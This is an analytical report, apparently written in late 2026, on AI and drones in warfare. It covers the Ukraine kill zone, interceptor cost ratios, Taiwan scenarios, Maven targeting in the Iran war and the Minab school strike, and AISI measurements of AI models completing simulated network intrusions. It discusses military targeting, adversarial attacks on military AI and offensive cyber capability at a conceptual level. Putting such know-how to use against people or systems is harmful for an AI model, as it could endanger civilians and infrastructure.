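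The ministry says that there is video of every hit and that Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation body, verifies it. But units earn points for verified kills and spend them on drones and other equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many as they can. The numbers also clash with outside estimates. Ukraine counts almost 34,000 Russians killed or irrecoverably wounded by drones in March alone, while CSIS estimates Russian casualties from all weapons in 2026 at between 30,000 and 34,000 a month. Both figures can be right only if drones caused nearly every Russian casualty that month. Drones very probably cause most Russian losses, but exact percentages are not very reliable.

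Drones have made movement deadly in a strip along the front that soldiers call the kill zone. A Ukrainian military spokesman put its depth at 20 km in September 2026, and CSIS puts it at 20 to 40 km. Walking 20 km at 4 km an hour would take a soldier five hours. CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* reported in June 2026 that Russian military bloggers, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate Ukraine's success, estimate that soldiers who reach certain parts of the front survive for 20 to 35 minutes on average. Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults and instead sends small groups of infantry to slip between Ukrainian positions.

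The front in the Ukraine war barely moves. CSIS measured how fast the main offensives of 2025 and early 2026 advanced, in metres per day, and compared them with earlier fighting. The figures for Ukraine's 2022 and 2023 offensives come from Defence Matters, which reported on an earlier edition of the comparison.

| Offensive | Attacker | Average advance per day |
|---|---|---|
| Opening invasion, 2022 | Russia | About 3,000 to more than 7,000 m |
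| Kharkiv, September 2022 | Ukraine | 7,400 m |
| Kherson, August to November 2022 | Ukraine | 590 m |
| Robotyne, June to August 2023 | Ukraine | 90 m |
| Pokrovsk, February 2024 to January 2026 | Russia | 70 m |
| Kostiantynivka, August 2025 to June 2026 | Russia | 50 m |
| Sloviansk, December 2025 to June 2026 | Russia | 90 m |
| Oleksandrivka, January to June 2026 | Ukraine | 90 m |

Russia's losses for each square kilometre it captures have also risen. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold* reports estimates of 53 in autumn 2024, 85 in 2025 and 290 in 2026. Some of the increase reflects the slower advance, since capturing less ground raises the figure even if total losses stay the same. The measure is meaningless for months such as April and May 2026, when Russia lost more ground than it took.

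### How much of this is due to AI

The war in Ukraine strongly favours defenders when the objective is taking ground. Attackers have to move in the open, where drones can spot and hit them more easily, while defenders can stay in a cellar or a trench. This applies to both sides, which is why Ukraine's counterattacks have been about as slow as Russia's offensives. Drones also help attackers. Rubikon, a Russian unit that specialises in drone warfare, hunts Ukrainian drone operators and cuts the supply lines behind them, and defenders cannot hold for long without supplies.

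AI cannot have caused the stalemate, because the stalemate came first. Ukraine advanced at 90 metres a day at Robotyne in the summer of 2023, against minefields and layered fortifications. Ukrainian forces first demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024. That year, when Russia was already advancing slowly towards Pokrovsk, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about one in 200 of the nearly 2 million drones it built. CSIS's *Russia's Grinding War in Ukraine* (January 2026) finds that Russia's main offensives since 2024 had averaged between 15 and 70 metres a day. That is no faster than in the months before homing software became common.

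The low price of drones explains more, because it allows them to be used in large numbers. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian output at about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. The 2025 output is enough for about twelve drones per kilometre every day, if spread evenly along a front of about 1,000 km. With that many, a defender can cover every place where an attacker might cross, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expected growth on both sides to favour defence under that condition. Mines and artillery still do much to keep attackers slow and scattered, and CSIS lists them alongside drones among the causes of the slow advance. It is hard to credit one weapon alone with the result, since a vehicle that stops in front of a minefield is an easy target for a drone.

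Drones can also resist jamming without AI. Some trail a thin optical fibre that carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam. The fibre limits how far they can fly, but over short distances it is a direct alternative to homing software.

AI more plausibly explains what changed in 2026. CSIS estimates that Russia suffered two to three casualties for every Ukrainian casualty during most of the war, and probably nearly eight in the first half of 2026. It attributes this largely to Ukraine's drones, including those with AI, and to their use against Russian supplies. The timing fits the spread of homing software from short-range to medium-range drones. But in early 2026 SpaceX also restricted Russia's access to its Starlink satellite network, which probably damaged Russian command and control, and Russia kept sending small groups of poorly trained men into the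 kill zone. AI probably made an existing stalemate more lethal for the side that kept attacking, but the casualty figures do not show by how much.

### Attacks far behind the front

Drones have helped attackers destroy targets such as refineries, which is a different objective from capturing territory. A long-range drone carries no crew, and the attacker does not have to hold the place it hits. The attacker can choose among thousands of targets, and the defender has to protect all of them or accept losses. CSIS collected data on more than 20,000 incidents involving Ukrainian strikes on Russian targets. Ukraine has hit refineries, rail lines and factories, some more than 300 km from its territory. These and closer strikes have reduced Russia's refining capacity, caused petrol shortages in some areas and largely knocked its navy out of the war, but they have not destroyed Russia's capacity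 to fight. Russia meanwhile bombards Ukrainian cities with drones and missiles, and neither side can stop the other's strikes.

The war with Iran followed the same pattern, with less sign of AI. After the United States and Israel began air strikes on 28 February 2026, Iran fired drones and missiles at American bases, Israel and the Gulf states. *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), by the security firm Recorded Future, attributes Iran's main military effects to tactics that predate the spread of AI, above all attacks in numbers large enough to overwhelm air defences. By 1 June 2026, nobody had publicly reported an AI module in the wreckage of an Iranian drone. Ukraine had found one in June 2025, in a Russian version of the Shahed, the long-range attack drone that Iran designed. The downed drone carried an Nvidia computer and a thermal camera that let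 it identify targets and steer to them without satellite navigation. Such software would let more of the drones that get through air defences hit valuable targets.

### Drones against interceptors

Whether a defender can keep up with such attacks depends on the cost-exchange ratio. *Everything an AI Knows About Drone Warfare* (2026), a blog whose title advertises its machine authorship, puts a Patriot interceptor missile at about $4 million and an Iranian Shahed-136 at $20,000 to $50,000. It cites a CSIS estimate of roughly $35,000 for the Shahed. Treat these as approximate. The ratio is then

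cost-exchange ratio = (price of one interceptor ÷ its probability of a hit) ÷ price of one drone

Dividing by the hit probability accounts for misses, assuming the defender keeps firing until it hits. If every Patriot hits, the ratio is 4,000,000 ÷ 35,000, so the defender spends about $114 to offset each dollar the attacker spends. The lowest and highest prices for the Shahed give ratios of 200 and 80, so the defender spends far more than the attacker at any plausible price.

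Ukraine began deploying interceptor drones with human pilots in August 2025. Maria Varenikova of the New York Times reported that AI-assisted interceptors had struck dozens of Shahed-type drones since November (reposted by JL, 2026). Their software locks onto the target and completes the final approach. This report assumes that such an interceptor costs $6,000, the price of a Hornet.

| Interceptor | Assumed probability of a hit | Spending per drone destroyed | Cost-exchange ratio |
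|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile, $4 million | 100% | $4,000,000 | 114 |
| Patriot missile, $4 million | 50% | $8,000,000 | 229 |
| Interceptor drone, $6,000 | 50% | $12,000 | 0.34 |
| Interceptor drone, $6,000 | 10% | $60,000 | 1.7 |

Defence costs the same as attack when the interceptor drone hits about 17 per cent of the time. Above that rate, defence is cheaper, and AI guidance could determine whether a defender exceeds it.

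The hit rates in the table are assumptions, because public claims from the two wars mostly count successes. On 3 March, for example, the United Arab Emirates said it had neutralised hundreds of Shahed drones of several types. We can't calculate the interception rate or the cost without knowing how many drones Iran launched and what the defenders fired. The figure still gives a sense of scale, since the Emirates claimed hundreds in the first four days of one war, while AI-assisted interceptors had destroyed dozens in Ukraine over several months.

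Even an effective, cheap defence can cost more than the attack if expensive missiles are needed to stop the few drones it misses. A hundred Shaheds cost $3.5 million. If cheap interceptors stop ninety-nine and a battery fires one Patriot at the last drone, the Patriot alone costs more than all hundred Shaheds.

Firing a $4 million missile at a drone may still be sensible, since the drone could be heading for a power station or a crowded building worth far more. The cost ratio shows whether the defender can keep doing it. Ukraine is short of PAC-3 missiles, the Patriot type it also needs against ballistic missiles, and Russia has exploited the shortage. A Ukrainian air force spokesman compared the problem to a goalkeeper facing ten balls at once.

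### Was there a revolution?

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, drones had a reputation for winning wars by themselves, mostly because of Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) examined that war and those in Libya and Syria. They rejected three popular claims: that drones favour attackers, that they help weak states against strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary.

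One argument about drones starts in the 1960s, when better radar and guided missiles made the air so deadly that aircraft and air defences each had to hide while trying to find the other. Drones face the same threat as other aircraft, and need jammers, decoys and skilled crews to survive it. Azerbaijan had all of these in its 2020 war with Armenia. It converted old Antonov An-2 light aircraft to fly by remote control and used them as bait. When Armenian radars switched on to track the aircraft, they revealed their own positions, and Azerbaijan destroyed them with missiles and attack drones. Armenia's air defences were mostly Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and some couldn't track small targets. More modern jammers and missiles made the drones less effective, but they arrived too late in the war to change the outcome.

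The evidence for the other two claims was no stronger. By 2020 Azerbaijan was spending about three times as much on defence as Armenia, so drones had helped the stronger side. Infantry decided the most important battle. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to the city of Shusha and fought in its streets while fog kept Azerbaijan's drones out of the battle.

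The war in Ukraine has confirmed the first finding for land warfare. Drones have not restored the advantage to attackers there, and the fighting has favoured defenders even more than Calcara and colleagues predicted. Their reasoning is less well supported. They expected jamming and air defences to limit drones, but they were writing about large ones that weigh more than 600 kg and fly for many hours at medium altitude. FPV drones are cheap enough that an army can lose several for every hit, and homing software makes jamming less effective. Their argument fits long-range attacks worst, because Shaheds and their Ukrainian counterparts get through defences more by numbers than by skill.

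The claim that drones help weaker militaries against stronger ones now looks partly right. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and cheap drones are a large part of the reason it has held out. But it has also had Western money, weapons and intelligence, and more than 500 drone companies. Because Ukraine has never had to rely on drones alone, its experience does not contradict the warning by Calcara and colleagues that drones could not make up for conventional inferiority by themselves.

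Close combat is now rarer but still happens. Ukraine typically keeps foot soldiers out of the kill zone, whereas Russia sends men through it, having no other way to take ground. These men move in small, scattered groups, as the theory predicts when exposure to fire is deadly. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, concluded that drones had not fundamentally changed the character of war and would not determine who won. The first conclusion is harder to defend now that a kill zone at least 20 km deep has driven tanks from assaults, but the second still stands.

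### Across the Taiwan Strait

American planners worry most about a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and they have hoped that drones would do there what they have done in Ukraine. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded American forces in the region, described filling the Taiwan Strait with unmanned craft to delay an invasion for a month while other forces arrived. *Swarms over the Strait*, a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats drones as useful to China as well as to Taiwan and the United States.

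China would enter a war over Taiwan with the stronger drone industry. DJI, the world's largest maker of commercial drones, is Chinese, and Ukrainian troops fly its Mavic quadcopters. CSIS noted in 2025 that China had banned the sale of key drone and microelectronic components to Ukraine. China could do the same to Taiwan and the United States. Ukraine went from making thousands of drones to millions in three years. A determined country can expand production that quickly when it can get parts, but in a war over Taiwan, China would control many of the factories that make them.

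Some lessons from Ukraine apply to defending against a landing. Ukraine has hardly any warships, yet it has largely denied Russia the use of its navy, and a troopship is a bigger target than an infantry squad and has nowhere to hide. Other lessons apply poorly, because a ship making 15 knots crosses 20 km in about 45 minutes, compared with five hours for a soldier on foot, and can carry guns, jammers and interceptors that no squad could. The strait is also about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a drone like the Hornet could barely cross it, and an FPV drone would have to be launched from the island or a nearby ship.

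Short-range drones favour whoever is already ashore, so the advantage can pass from Taiwan to China during an invasion. Taiwanese troops could use them to sink landing craft and pin survivors to the beach. But if Chinese troops gained a foothold, or China brought drone crews close inshore, the same weapons would stop Taiwanese reserves from reaching the beach. Taiwan would then be the attacker locally, and its counterattack would face the same kind of kill zone that has slowed both armies in Ukraine.

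China could blockade Taiwan without landing troops. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian explosive drone boat struck the tanker MKD Vyom, and Iran disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz with attacks and with mines that were probably conventional, according to Recorded Future. China could threaten ships bound for Taiwan in the same way, and Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Escorts would then be firing expensive interceptors at cheap drones. The United States and Taiwan could use similar weapons against Chinese shipping, but that would not bring fuel to the island.

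Ukraine can also replace the drones it loses, because parts reach it over land. In 2025 it made more than 12,000 FPV drones a day. An island under blockade would need about 370,000 in storage to fight at that rate for a month.

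## AI in intelligence and targeting

Before armed forces can strike with a drone or a missile, they have to find a target, check what it is and decide whether to hit it. They increasingly use decision-support systems for this work. The main American one is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Its largest test so far has been the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

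### From sensor to strike

If a satellite photographs a mobile radar in southern Iran, there is a good chance that no human will ever look at the picture. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an executive at the commercial satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Recognition software therefore goes through the images first and draws a yellow box around anything that looks like a radar, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label.

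Analysts have good reason to check Maven's output. Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, cited by Air Force Times, put the software's accuracy at roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then.

The next step is to combine the picture with other evidence, such as a radar signal intercepted from the same spot. In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data. Analysts used to collect such evidence from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software gathered all the data instantly, the same analysts could handle about 33 times as many targets,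 provided nothing else held them up.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the steps between finding a target, such as a radar, and striking it, based on an account by the journalist Shashank Joshi. Intelligence staff enter the radar in a database of thousands of possible targets, and keep a separate list of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. A "weaponeer" matches the target with a munition, and a lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of a strike would be. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for each unit. Maven helps with several of these steps. For example, it can rank the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user can order the attack from the same screen. After the strike, it can go through the damage reports and produce a new target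 list within minutes, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

AI can greatly reduce the number of people needed for targeting. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people.

Human review is harder to speed up. If a reviewer takes half an hour per target, a hundred targets require 50 hours of review, or about four people each working one twelve-hour shift. A thousand targets require about 42 people. A force that speeds up everything before the review has to find more reviewers or reduce the time they have for each target.

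### Thirteen thousand targets

Official counts from the Iran campaign indicate roughly how fast the whole process ran. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports more than 5,500 by 11 March, and Klare cites a White House total of more than 13,000 in 38 days.

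| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rest of the first 12 days | 4,500 | 410 |
| Next 26 days | 7,500 | 290 |

Al-Monitor (2026) cites a similar estimate from CSIS, of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

Maven did not become slower after the first day, so something else must have slowed the strikes. The opening attack could use targets that staff had chosen in advance and forces already in position. After that, aircraft had to return, refuel and reload, and crews had to rest. Munitions stocks also run down, although the public figures do not show how far this limited the campaign. A shortage of targets is a less convincing explanation for the early slowdown, because American forces struck about 7,500 more targets after President Trump reportedly said on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target".

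CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, that the assault was nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. CSIS and Cooper may be counting different things, but a force that could manage half as much in 2003 did not need Maven for most of the increase. Maven may have contributed more by reducing the number of people the work takes.

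### What the software did

Cooper said on 11 March that AI tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or even days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not name any system. The next day Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how Maven identifies targets, finds the unit best placed to strike them and proposes a course of action. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would comment to Al-Monitor on how well Maven had performed in the war.

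The most specific official claim about time saved is about warning aircrews of threats. An American general said AI had cut the time needed to get a warning to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

Accounts of what language models did are less consistent. Maven's users had access to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which can summarise documents and answer questions in ordinary English. Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* recounts a Washington Post report, citing unnamed sources, that Maven "powered by Claude" had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, and Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps users work with Maven's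 other software. Both accounts could be true if Claude sorted and ranked what other programs had found. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said in an interview that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets.

Other claims have even less support. A single anonymous official, quoted by CSIS, estimated that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from recognition software. SOFREP's *Pentagon Bets $15B on Artificial Intelligence to Outthink Adversaries* says the United States launched roughly 900 missiles within twelve hours, but gives no source.

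### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, reports at least 157 deaths, the vast majority of them children. Analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American missile that Iran does not have. Arab News reports that the United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, as of late November, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry.

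The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the compound, and satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that an American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database. The database continued to list the whole site as military.

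Sources disagree about whether AI made this error more likely to end in a strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) cites former officers and others familiar with the campaign who blamed the people who compile target lists. They said the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound was probably on a list analysts had built over decades. Software that compares old and new images might even have caught the mistake.

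In September, Bloomberg reported that officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry said some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The officials also said that work that used to take hours was being done in minutes, and that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams, which had lost staff, had reviewed the site. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target.

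These accounts agree that the database was wrong and that people failed to correct it. They differ on whether staff checked less carefully because they trusted Maven. No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders have to rely on unnamed officials, a company with contracts to protect and a command that approved the target.

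Speed makes bad data more dangerous. Suppose one target entry in every 500 is wrong and reviewers miss it. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one every five days on average, while a force that strikes 1,000 will hit two a day and have little time to learn from the first. Faster tools could also give staff more time to check each target, unless commanders use all the time saved to strike more. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where the United States tried early versions of Maven.

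According to Arab News, Israeli forces in Gaza used several AI systems, including Habsora ("the Gospel") and Lavender, to propose targets, munitions and strike schedules. The number of targets analysts produced reportedly rose from about 50 a year to as many as 100 a day. This comparison of an average with a peak exaggerates the increase, but even ten targets a day would be more than seventy times the old rate. The Israeli outlet +972 reported that Lavender produced vast lists that people checked only briefly.

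### What a side gains by moving first

Faster targeting can increase first-strike advantage, especially against weapons that move. Suppose that a missile launcher stays in each hiding place for two hours, and that a satellite spots it at a random moment during its stay. If the strike arrives T hours later, the probability that the launcher is still there is

P = 1 − T/2, or zero if T is more than 2

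A cruise missile flying at 900 km an hour takes 67 minutes to cover 1,000 km. It always arrives too late if staff need an hour to approve the target, but has a 43 per cent chance of arriving in time if they need one minute.

Suppose two rivals each have 100 such launchers, and each can spot all of the other's. If staff work is slow, a side that strikes first still faces all 100. If staff work is fast, it faces only 57 on average, and each side knows it would lose an average of 43 of its own by waiting for the other to strike. Software that speeds up staff work can therefore give even a side that wants peace a reason to fire first in a crisis, without any change in the missiles.

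Launchers that move every half hour would be safe again, at least from a missile with a 67-minute flight. Moving so often wears out crews and vehicles, though, and makes the launchers easier to see. A ballistic missile or a drone already circling overhead would also arrive much sooner. (The danger is greatest if the launchers are nuclear.)

The war with Iran suggests that striking first brought a real but limited advantage. The first day's strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Yet CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes an American military report that calls Iran's response in the opening hours "the most intense sustained aerial attack" on American forces since the Second World War. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that by 10 March Iran's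 drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and its ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent. American strikes probably account for much of the fall, but Iran may also have been saving its remaining weapons.

### Seeing an attack coming

The same surveillance can make a surprise attack harder. An invasion or a long air campaign needs fuel, munitions, tanker aircraft and ships in the right places, and recognition software can count them at every known base whenever a satellite passes over. With a week's warning, the defender can scatter its aircraft, move its leaders and put its air defences on alert. The attacker then has less to gain from going first and may decide not to attack.

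Warnings of attack have a mixed record. In the winter of 2021–22, American officials watched Russian forces gather around Ukraine and publicly predicted the invasion, but Russia still invaded. Israel closely watched its border with Gaza and had long used AI in its military, yet Hamas took it by surprise on 7 October 2023.

Iran also had some warning. Three weeks before the war, Cooper made an announcement from an American aircraft carrier in the Arabian Sea, and the Pentagon moved most of its troops out of Kuwait before the fighting began. Iran's heavy response within hours suggests that it had prepared. But knowing that an attack was likely did not save Khamenei, because Iran would also have needed to know when the attack would come and which buildings it would hit.

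Warning helps least against forces that are always ready to fire. If a missile battery can launch from its normal position, satellite images will show no buildup beforehand. AI may therefore make large invasions harder to hide but do little to reveal a sudden missile strike. Warning can also be destabilising, because a defender that sees an attack coming and can also target quickly may decide to strike first.

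### Attacking the system itself

A military that depends on AI gives its opponent something new to attack. The opponent can jam data links, break into the network, feed it false information, build decoys that fool the recognition software, or bomb the building where the servers are. The European Leadership Network notes that cyber attacks on AI systems often take less skill and money than designing and training them, and that making AI more robust frequently reduces its performance somewhat. The Atlantic Council, by contrast, argues that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability, though it does leave more room for human error.

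*Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British Foreign Office, examines how attacks on military AI could affect strategic stability. It points out that most research on military AI and stability assumes that the systems work, and gives little attention to what happens when an enemy disrupts them. It considers the effects of attacks on credibility, escalation, trust and attribution, and recommends ways to make them less likely and less harmful.

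In a crisis, a threat to respond quickly is less credible if the other side thinks it can disable the software behind it. A commander whose screens go blank may think a larger attack has begun and escalate. If an opponent has altered the data once, staff may stop trusting even correct warnings. A sabotaged system can also look like a faulty one, so a government may blame a rival for an ordinary bug or miss a real attack.

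*The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions*, a 2019 paper by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, argues that new technology can make a force much more effective while leaving it dependent on something an enemy can disable. The enemy then has a reason to attack that weak point at the very start of a conflict, before the force can use its advantage. The force also has a reason to act early, while its systems still work. These incentives depend on the technology being both important to the force and vulnerable to attack.

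The exercises with Maven show how dependence could arise. Twenty people with the software did work that had once taken more than two thousand. If the army reassigned the other staff and the software then failed, those remaining would be about 1 per cent of the number needed to do the work without it. An enemy that disabled Maven for the first two days of a war could gain more than by destroying a few squadrons. The White House count of targets in Iran includes more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, so the United States clearly thinks such systems are worth attacking early.

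The Pentagon has already had trouble replacing one part of Maven, even without enemy interference. In early 2026 it fell out with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the model within six months. Claude had been the only language model available in Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that he could not easily switch to another, because connecting a model to classified networks takes a lot of work.

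Militaries can reduce what an enemy would gain from a first strike on their AI. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) advises the Pentagon to build more robust models and combine data properly, so that attacks require far more resources from an adversary. For example, a painted decoy may fool a camera but will not fool a heat sensor unless the enemy also heats it. Backup networks and staff who can still work without the software would also help, but keeping them gives up some of the savings that made AI attractive.

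### Would it work against a major power?

Iran was a favourable opponent for a war fought with AI. American satellites could watch the country with little risk of attack, and the United States could keep finding and striking targets for weeks. China and Russia have both tested weapons that destroy satellites, and both can jam signals on a large scale. The Atlantic Council argues that winning such a war requires control of the electromagnetic spectrum, the radio and radar frequencies over which sensors and weapons communicate. The United States could not count on having that control near China's coast.

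A major power would also have more time and money to hide its forces. A Ukrainian quoted by Air Force Times says automatic targeting finds fewer than half the targets because the rest are camouflaged. A former deputy defence minister told the BBC that Ukraine's AI analyses more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month. Neither this nor Russia's software has produced a quick victory.

The United States may be better prepared for China in one respect, because the Defense Intelligence Agency's files on Chinese bases may be more up to date than its file on Minab. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the agency, which focused more on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. But China is much larger than Iran and has far more sites to track.

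Maven can help a commander destroy a thousand targets, but that does not force a government to surrender. Fast targeting did not bring a clear victory over Iran. O'Connor reports that nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, thinks that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

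Iran's response may be a better guide to a war with China than the American strikes. On 1 March an undetected Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. Soldiers there said that before the war they had seen intelligence that the site was on an Iranian target list. China has many more missiles than Iran and could aim them at the headquarters and communications that American targeting depends on.

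## AI in cyber attack and defence

An enemy may be able to stop a headquarters from communicating by breaking into its computers, without firing a missile at it. AI models became much better at breaking into networks during 2026. They also became better at finding the weaknesses that defenders need to repair, because breaking in starts with finding a weakness.

### One skill, two uses

A person or an AI model finds a flaw in a program by reading the code, guessing where it might go wrong and testing the guess. The method is the same for attackers and defenders, and NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* warns that malicious users will benefit along with software developers. After finding a flaw, an attacker has to turn it into a reliable way in and usually needs several more steps to reach anything valuable. A defender has to write a fix, check that it breaks nothing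 else and install it on every machine that runs the program.

The outcome therefore depends on which side gets the better AI model first. Under Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, suppose a program has ten undiscovered flaws. If the attacker finds eight and the defender finds four, the defender misses 60 per cent of them, so the attacker keeps 8 × 0.6 = 4.8 usable flaws on average. If the attacker finds four and the defender finds eight, the attacker keeps 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The total amount of searching is the same in both cases, but the attacker ends up with six times as many usable flaws in the first.

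### Repairs that arrive late

That calculation treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but the flaw stays dangerous on every machine that has not received the repair. Suppose the defender finds eight flaws and the repairs have reached half the machines. On the other half, the attacker can still use all four flaws it found, so the average across all machines is 2.4 usable flaws instead of 0.8. The defender could have done as well by finding only four flaws and repairing them everywhere.

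Even this is optimistic, because attackers can also learn from a repair where the flaw was. On a machine without the repairs, they can then use the eight flaws the defender found as well as the 0.8 it missed.

| Share of machines repaired | Usable flaws per machine, if attackers learn nothing from the repairs | Usable flaws per machine, if attackers learn everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 8.8 |
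| 50% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| All | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the defender had never looked for flaws, the attacker would have had four to use. In the right-hand column, the average machine is exposed to more than four until 60 per cent of machines have the repairs.

If half of the remaining machines install the repairs each week, 60 per cent will have them after about nine days. An attacker who needs four weeks to work out an attack from the repairs will find 6 per cent of machines still vulnerable, while one who needs a single day will find 91 per cent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to shorten this interval further by 2027, according to Tech Monitor. It now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

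AI can also help write and test software fixes, but someone still has to install them, and some machines cannot be updated. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* describes old systems in the energy sector that were not designed to be connected to the internet. Armed forces have a similar problem with ships and aircraft that stay in service for decades. The NCSC thinks attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in such old technology on a large scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

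Recent attacks suggest that delays in fixing known weaknesses already matter more than the discovery of new ones. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the agency found that the weaknesses were not new and that ordinary attackers could already have exploited them. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

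### What models could do in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives two estimates of how long this length takes to double, which are eight months (made in November 2025) and 4.7 months (made in February 2026). Over a year, the length would increase by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

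Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. It is hard to tell by how much, because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them. AISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task, which makes models easier to compare over time but understates what they can do.

Longer tests take place on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model solved a second range, Cooling Tower, until May. In December AISI reported results from a third, Zero Energy, which has stronger security.

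| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
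| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

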